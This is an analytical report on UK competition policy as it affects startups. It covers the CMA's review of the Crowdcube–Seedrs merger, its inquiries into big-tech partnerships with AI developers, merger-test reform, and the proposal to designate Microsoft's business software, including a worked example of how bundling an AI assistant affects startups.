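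Crowdcube and Seedrs had disagreed with the CMA about what market they were in. According to the CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Crowdcube Limited of Seedrs Limited* (2021), they arranged between 90 and 100 percent of UK equity crowdfunding deals in 2020, in which many people buy small stakes in a company through an online platform. The companies preferred to measure their share of all equity finance for small and medium-sized businesses, including venture capital and angel investors (wealthy individuals who invest their own money). By that measure, their combined share in 2018 was 7.5 percent, or 3.4 percent on a larger estimate of the market.

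The choice decided whether the CMA could review the merger. Seedrs had UK turnover of about £4 million, far below the £70 million then required, so the CMA had to rely on the share of supply test. A share of 7.5 percent would not have met that test. The CMA argued that the category used in the test does not have to be an economic market, and noted that both companies used the phrase "equity crowdfunding" on their websites.

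When the CMA assessed whether the merger would do harm, it found from internal documents that Crowdcube and Seedrs tracked each other closely and paid very little attention to venture capital firms or angel investors. Businesses that had raised money on one platform tended to name the other as their best alternative. Crowdcube had also copied a Seedrs feature that let the platform hold shares on investors' behalf.

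Some of the evidence favoured the companies. Investors on both platforms were more likely to say they would invest elsewhere, or not at all, than to say they would switch to the other platform. Seedrs explained that its documents rarely named venture capital firms because it competed with them as a group. Both companies also supplied data on businesses they had failed to win, many of which had raised money elsewhere. The CMA gave this data limited weight, partly because neither company had done such an analysis before the investigation.

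The CMA's argument is more convincing, at least on the risk of higher fees. A platform with a tiny share of all equity finance can still raise its fees if its customers have no equally good alternative. The group argues that a merged platform might compete better with venture capital, which would be a benefit to weigh against that risk. The CMA considered such benefits but found too little evidence that they would outweigh the loss of competition between the two platforms.

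The case also doesn't fit the exit argument well. Seedrs's shareholders would have received shares in the merged company, not cash, so they would still have needed an exit. Both companies had warned that at least one of them would probably fail without the merger. According to the group's own evidence, Crowdcube then raised more investment and Seedrs sold itself to the American company Republic for $100 million. The timing helped, since Hallas and de Coverly Veale report that investment in UK startups reached a record in the first half of 2021. But both companies did carry on without the merger, as the CMA had predicted.

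The £10 million condition that the group called too low might also have protected the merger of Crowdcube and Seedrs from review. In their 2019 financial years, Crowdcube had UK turnover of £7.2 million and Seedrs about £4 million, so on those figures the CMA could not review the same merger today. The CMA redacted the 2020 figures. Crowdcube's UK turnover would have had to grow by 39 percent to exceed £10 million, which is possible, as its worldwide revenue had grown by 47 percent the year before.

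### The case for AI partnerships

An AI partnership can give a startup much of what a takeover would, while its founders keep the company. Ali defended these deals in a paper for the Startup Coalition in late 2025. She argued that few startups can afford the compute, data and specialist staff that advanced models need, and that the government can't make up the shortfall alone. Larger firms can provide capital, "unfettered access to compute infrastructure" and a faster route to customers.

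Ali accepted that the CMA had a legitimate reason to look at the partnerships, since many people think regulators acted too slowly in earlier digital markets. But she thought this worry was producing a "rapid, undifferentiated response" that risked misreading a young industry. She also said firms were increasingly choosing alternative deal structures to reduce regulatory risk.

In May 2024 civil society critics of the CMA, including Article 19 (2024), Foxglove and the Open Markets Institute, asked it to investigate Microsoft's and Amazon's deals with AI developers and, if necessary, undo them. They wanted it to find out whether Mistral, Inflection and Anthropic could still compete freely for customers, including against their investors, and whether the investors were steering the startups' research, for instance towards closed models or away from building models at all. Balanced Economy Project's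 *Civil society submission to the UK's CMA on dangerous AI partnerships* quotes their claim that large technology firms had "carefully structured deals to avoid scrutiny".

Researchers disagree in much the same way. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *The Dilemma of AI Alliances* (2025) summarises work by Josef Drexl and Daria Kim, who see efficiencies in the partnerships but also significant risks to competition in innovation. *AI Partnerships and Competition*, from ICLE, an American law and economics centre, argues that the partnerships often help competition and that evidence of harm is limited.

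The CMA looked at five of these deals:

- Microsoft and Mistral AI (May 2024): the CMA found that the deal did not qualify for investigation.
- Microsoft and Inflection AI (September 2024): Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's team and licensed its technology. The CMA treated this as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor.
- Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024): the deal did not qualify, because Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too low.
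- Google and Anthropic (November 2024): the deal did not qualify, because Google had not gained material influence.
- Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025): the deal did not qualify. The CMA thought Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, but had not since moved to a higher level of control.

The CMA did not block or change any of the five deals. It distinguished between them on their facts, which is hard to reconcile with Ali's description of an undifferentiated response. The response was not rapid either, since Microsoft and OpenAI waited about 15 months for a decision. The record does support her point about predictability, because the two companies spent much of that time not knowing whether the CMA had the power to review their deal.

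The results also leave the civil society groups' questions unanswered, because the CMA went on to decide whether the deal would harm competition only in the Inflection case. The OpenAI decision shows how a partnership can escape review. The CMA normally has four months to act after a merger becomes public, but Microsoft's first investment was more than four years old when the CMA began asking about it.

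Anthropic took money from both Amazon and Google and so did not depend on a single backer, which is some evidence for Ali's view. But Amazon's deal might not fall outside the CMA's jurisdiction so easily today. The large acquirer test came into force in January 2025, and Amazon could plausibly meet it through its share of cloud services or online retail. The CMA would still have to show that Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

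### Reforming the merger tests

Ali welcomed the CMA's "4Ps", its commitment to pace, predictability, proportionality and process. In practice, the commitment has mostly led to faster procedures and more openness to remedies. The law firm Ashurst reported that the CMA now aims to limit the stage before a formal merger review to 40 working days, compared with an average of 65. Ali thought some of the changes needed legislation, not just new guidance and a change of culture.

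The government moved in that direction a few months later. It opened a consultation on competition reform on 20 January 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the UK Department for Business and Trade for Its Consultation* (2026). Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat* explains that the government proposed to narrow the share of supply test and write a definition of material influence into law. Both tests would use closed lists of criteria, whereas the CMA can currently consider factors outside its list for material influence in exceptional cases.

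A closed list would not necessarily shrink the CMA's powers. Lawyers writing for Mondaq noted that the proposed definition still covered "commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements", and concluded that the CMA could have opened all its AI partnership inquiries under the new rules. A contract to supply compute would seem to fit that category easily. The lawyers also worried about a new criterion, access to confidential strategic information, because many passive investors expect to receive it.

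The change to the share of supply test might not satisfy the group either. Crowdcube and Seedrs objected to the category the CMA had chosen, not to how it measured their share. If the CMA can still choose a category as narrow as equity crowdfunding and count deals within it, their share would remain above 90 percent even with a closed list of measures.

UK Private Capital, which represents investors, welcomed the narrowing of the powers but doubted that closed lists were the best way to do it. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb said the proposals did not go far enough, while the CMA thought that more sweeping changes were unnecessary and could create uncertainty. By the time the plans had become a Competition Reform Bill, The Entrepreneurs Network, the think tank that wrote the 2022 startup manifesto with Coadec, opposed much of the package. In *Compete Overhaul*, it repeated the argument that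 founders need exits and feared that the reforms would allow more intervention.

A search found no response from the Startup Coalition itself. Ali's paper suggests that the group would support the aim of more predictable merger control, but it doesn't indicate whether the group thinks these tests would achieve it.

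## Platforms, bundling and business software

The Startup Coalition has asked the CMA to do more about business software. It describes this as the market where the "average" British tech startup operates, and many of those startups sell to companies that already use Microsoft's products.

### A route to customers and a rival

A startup can depend on Microsoft to reach its customers while competing with Microsoft for them. One example is a startup that sells an AI tool for writing up meetings to companies that use Microsoft Teams. The tool has to connect to Teams, and the customers' staff sign in through Microsoft's identity software and keep their notes in Word. Microsoft also sells Copilot, an AI assistant that can write up meetings.

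A platform owner in this position can favour its own product by including it in a package, making it the default, or giving it access to data that outside developers can't reach. Data access matters a lot for AI, because an assistant that can't read a company's emails and files is not much use, however good the underlying model is.

The owner won't necessarily do any of this, since outside products also make its platform worth more. Microsoft (2026) made this argument to the CMA, citing Darktrace, a security company founded in Cambridge that competes with Microsoft's security products and also sells software that works alongside them. But the owner has less reason to help once an outside product starts to replace something it sells. Darktrace shows that a company can do well in that position, but this one example doesn't show how many smaller companies have failed in it.

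### What the group told the CMA

The CMA opened its SMS investigation into Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026. The Startup Coalition welcomed it in a two-page response that made four points.

The Startup Coalition's main point was about bundling, which means selling products together so that the buyer gets one with another for little or no extra charge. The group accepted that bundling is often legitimate and can give customers more products for less money. But it said that startups cannot win a sale when the customer has already paid for a competing component or received it with other software, "regardless of relative quality". It wanted the CMA to tackle the practice in general as well as individual cases.

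The second point was that AI is not a separate market, because companies are building it into "every layer" of business software. If so, the CMA can't rule out a competition problem just by counting Copilot's many rivals. AI would be a feature of email, spreadsheets and security tools, and the company that controls those products would have a strong influence over which AI people use at work.

The group also supported the CMA's earlier finding that Microsoft's software licensing harms competition in cloud services, and asked the CMA to examine licensing for AI services too. The group did not describe a harmful AI licence. One possibility is a licence that charges a company extra for letting another firm's AI agent, but not Copilot, work in its Microsoft software.

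Its last request was for speed, which it called the "single most valuable thing" the CMA could offer startups.

The bundling argument is plausible, but the Startup Coalition gave the CMA little to test it with. It named no startup that had lost a customer to a bundle and did not explain how to tell a harmful bundle from a helpful one. The CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) page lists 33 responses, including a 64-page paper from Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns for browser competition. Length alone doesn't make a response useful, but the Startup Coalition says its community includes more than 4,000 startups, and it could have asked some of them what happened when they tried to sell against Microsoft.

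### Five pounds against zero

In a hypothetical case, a company pays £20 per user per month for an office suite that includes an AI assistant, and a startup offers a better assistant for £5. The company needs the suite's email and spreadsheets, so it will pay the £20 whether or not it uses the included assistant. Because the included assistant adds nothing to the company's bill, the startup's assistant has to be worth at least £5 more than the included one to win the sale.

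Suppose the company values the suite's assistant at £6 per user and the startup's at £9. The table compares the bundle with separate prices of £16 for the suite and £4 for its assistant.

| Per user per month | Suite's assistant | Startup's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the company | £6 | £9 |
| Extra cost with the bundle | £0 | £5 |
| Gain with the bundle | £6 | £4 |
| Extra cost with separate prices | £4 | £5 |
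| Gain with separate prices | £2 | £4 |

The company keeps the suite's assistant when the two are bundled, but buys the startup's when the suite and its assistant are priced separately. Neither product has changed, and the owner still charges £20 for the suite and its assistant together.

The startup can still beat the bundle if its tool is worth more than £11. That may be easier than it sounds. If an employee costs £30 an hour, £5 pays for ten minutes, so the tool only has to save ten minutes a month more than the suite's assistant does. A specialist product for lawyers or accountants might manage that easily. The startup can also sell to just the 20 people in a company of 200 who would use it most. So "regardless of relative quality" is too strong, because a startup can still win customers from the bundle if its product is much better, rather than just somewhat better.

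Besides the subscription, buyers may have to pay for training, security administration and connections to their existing systems, as Salvador (2026) pointed out in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*. If these cost £60 per user and the company keeps the tool for two years, they add £2.50 a month, so the startup's tool now has to be worth £7.50 a month more than the suite's. A platform owner that makes connections difficult can therefore make it harder for the startup to win without changing any price.

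Whether the bundle is good for the customer depends on what the suite would cost without the assistant. If the suite alone cost £16, the company in the table would be £2 per user better off buying it and the startup's assistant than taking the bundle. At £18 the company would break even, and if the owner removed the assistant but still charged £20, the company would be £2 per user worse off. An order to unbundle could therefore leave customers worse off unless the suite's price falls too.

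The benefit of a bundle is clearer for a company that would never have paid for an assistant, if the price of the suite stays the same. Microsoft argues that small firms and public bodies with few resources often prefer a single supplier, which is probably true of a firm with no IT staff. But these gains may not last. Every query to an AI assistant uses compute, and the suite's owner may eventually raise the price of the suite to cover that cost. If rival startups have given up by then, the owner will also have less reason to improve the assistant.

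Microsoft disputes that the startup's £5 should be compared with zero, because it sells Copilot as an "optional paid add-on". For that product, the comparison is with whatever Microsoft charges. But Microsoft also told the CMA that software companies have to add AI to products their customers already use to stay competitive. When they add it at no extra charge, the comparison with zero applies. A sensible rule would have to separate the two cases, which the group's response did not do.

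### The proposal to designate Microsoft

On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft as having strategic market status (SMS) in business software. The proposal covers PC operating systems, productivity suites, security software, server operating systems and relational databases, which store structured records such as customer lists. According to Reuters' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* (2026), the products under investigation have around 20 million monthly users in the UK.

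The CMA thought Microsoft's strength came from the barriers customers face when they try to switch. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, explains that these barriers include commercial practices that encourage customers to take more Microsoft products, and the advantage those products gain from working together.

The CMA has not found that Microsoft is shutting out rivals to Copilot. It plans to examine whether customers can freely choose their AI tools and whether other AI providers have a "level playing field", according to *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026). It is also concerned that customers may not buy an alternative when Microsoft's package already includes the feature. The Startup Coalition makes essentially the same argument. In June the CMA appointed Jigsaw Research to study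 how Microsoft's UK customers choose software and whether they can switch, which should help show how often bundling determines what they buy.

Microsoft replied in October that all its products, including Copilot, were "open and interoperable". In its June response, it had argued that the five activities face different competitors and do not form a single ecosystem, and that AI now lets small teams build tools that compete with established products. It had also pointed to the size of its AI rivals, with Google's Gemini at over 900 million monthly users and ChatGPT at 900 million weekly users.

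Those figures are good evidence that Microsoft has not shut rivals out of the market for AI assistants. They are weaker evidence that startups can compete, since Google and OpenAI can reach the public without Microsoft and can afford to give a product away. Cheaper software development lets more companies build a meeting tool, but they all still have to connect it to Teams. Microsoft's most useful claim may be that outside AI providers can use the same technical connections as Microsoft itself. The CMA can check this, and if it is true for everything Copilot does, the concern about access largely disappears and the one about pricing remains.

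ITIF, an American technology think tank, opposed designation in its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), arguing that Copilot had too many strong competitors to hold substantial market power. That may be true, but Copilot is not one of the five activities in the proposal. The Act allows rules that stop a designated firm from making users of one product take another, so the CMA could restrict how Microsoft sells Copilot with Office without showing that Copilot itself is dominant.

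ITIF had a better argument about the suite. It said that Google Workspace had long been gaining share and that AI startups such as Gamma (slides) and Fyxer (email) were already building replacements for the main office tools. The CMA has to look at least five years ahead, and it is hard to predict with confidence what office software will look like in the early 2030s.

Most first-round respondents to the CMA disagreed with ITIF. Adshead (2026), in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*, counted 25 organisations in favour of designation. Respondents included Killinghall Parish Council, but also several of Microsoft's competitors, such as the browser makers Mozilla and Vivaldi, so the count is not a survey of Microsoft's customers.

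The CMA published the responses to its proposal on 2 December. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reported that Google and the Open Cloud Coalition supported it, while Microsoft objected that commercial success is not evidence of entrenched power. The article named only those three respondents, so it is unclear whether the Startup Coalition wrote in again. The CMA must make its final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). If it designates Microsoft, it would still need to impose a conduct requirement to restrict bundling.

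### Google and Apple

The CMA's three existing designations cover Google in search and both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. They followed investigations the CMA opened in January 2025, as Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* noted.

In June 2026 the CMA imposed new requirements on Google's search services. According to Reuters, Google must let publishers stop it using their content in its AI features and be more open about how it ranks results. Better information about rankings could help startups that find customers through search. On mobile platforms, the CMA has so far relied on the commitments it accepted in February. The commitments matter to any startup with a phone app, because Apple and Google run the stores that distribute the app and also make apps that may compete with it.

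The Startup Coalition did not mention any of these designations in its May 2026 response. The response was a two-page paper about Microsoft, so readers would not expect it to cover search or app stores. The omission could look suspicious because the group has reportedly received money from Google, but it doesn't show whether the group supports, opposes or has no view on the Google and Apple designations.

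### How quickly the CMA should act

Others also wanted the CMA to move faster. On 26 May 2026, 19 signatories sent ministers and the CMA an open letter, *Standing up for fair competition and real choice online*. They complained that enforcement of the Act was falling well short of expectations, and asked for clear timelines, more resources for the Digital Markets Unit and faster action on browsers, search and app stores. The signatories included Epic Games, Mozilla, the consumer group Which?, the think tank IPPR and the investment firm Form Ventures.

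The Startup Coalition did not sign, but this may mean little because it is unclear whether anyone asked it to. It agreed with the signatories that delay helps incumbents, but they wanted faster enforcement across the whole regime, while its response covered only business software. The group's impatience was fairly new. In February 2025 it had praised the CMA's "wait and see" approach to AI in cloud services, where startups are mainly customers of the large firms rather than competitors.

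CCIA, a trade association whose members compete with Microsoft, also wanted the CMA to act quickly, mainly on licensing. It asked the CMA to develop licensing rules while the SMS investigation was still running, because the cloud investigation had already found harm. It cited a poll of 512 UK IT decision-makers, in which 67 percent said restrictive licences often made it harder to take decisions that would raise productivity. It was more relaxed about AI than the Startup Coalition was. It thought the CMA should generally support companies that build AI into existing services, and be sceptical only where a customer's existing software commitments keep other companies' AI out.

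ITIF preferred to leave all of this to ordinary competition law. It pointed out that neither the UK nor, before Brexit, the EU had brought a significant case of this kind against Microsoft for decades, and took this as a sign that existing law was adequate. The lack of cases could equally mean that they are too slow or difficult to bring.

The European case over Microsoft Teams suggests that ordinary competition law is at least slow. Slack, a rival messaging company, complained in 2020 about Microsoft tying Teams to its office software. According to Slaughter and May, the European Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2023 and accepted commitments from Microsoft in 2025. ITIF cited the outcome as proof that ordinary law can deal with bundling, while Google cited it to the CMA as a precedent for prompt intervention. The case produced a remedy, but a startup without Slack's resources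 might not have survived the five years it took.

The Act has been quicker so far, but the CMA still took 17 months to get from opening its Google search investigation to imposing the June 2026 requirements. At the same pace, the first rules for Microsoft would arrive in October 2027. The Startup Coalition asked for speed on both licensing and AI bundling. The CMA could probably move faster on licensing, where it has already investigated and found harm. It has no such finding on AI bundling, and a rushed order to unbundle could raise customers' bills unless it also dealt with the price of the suite.
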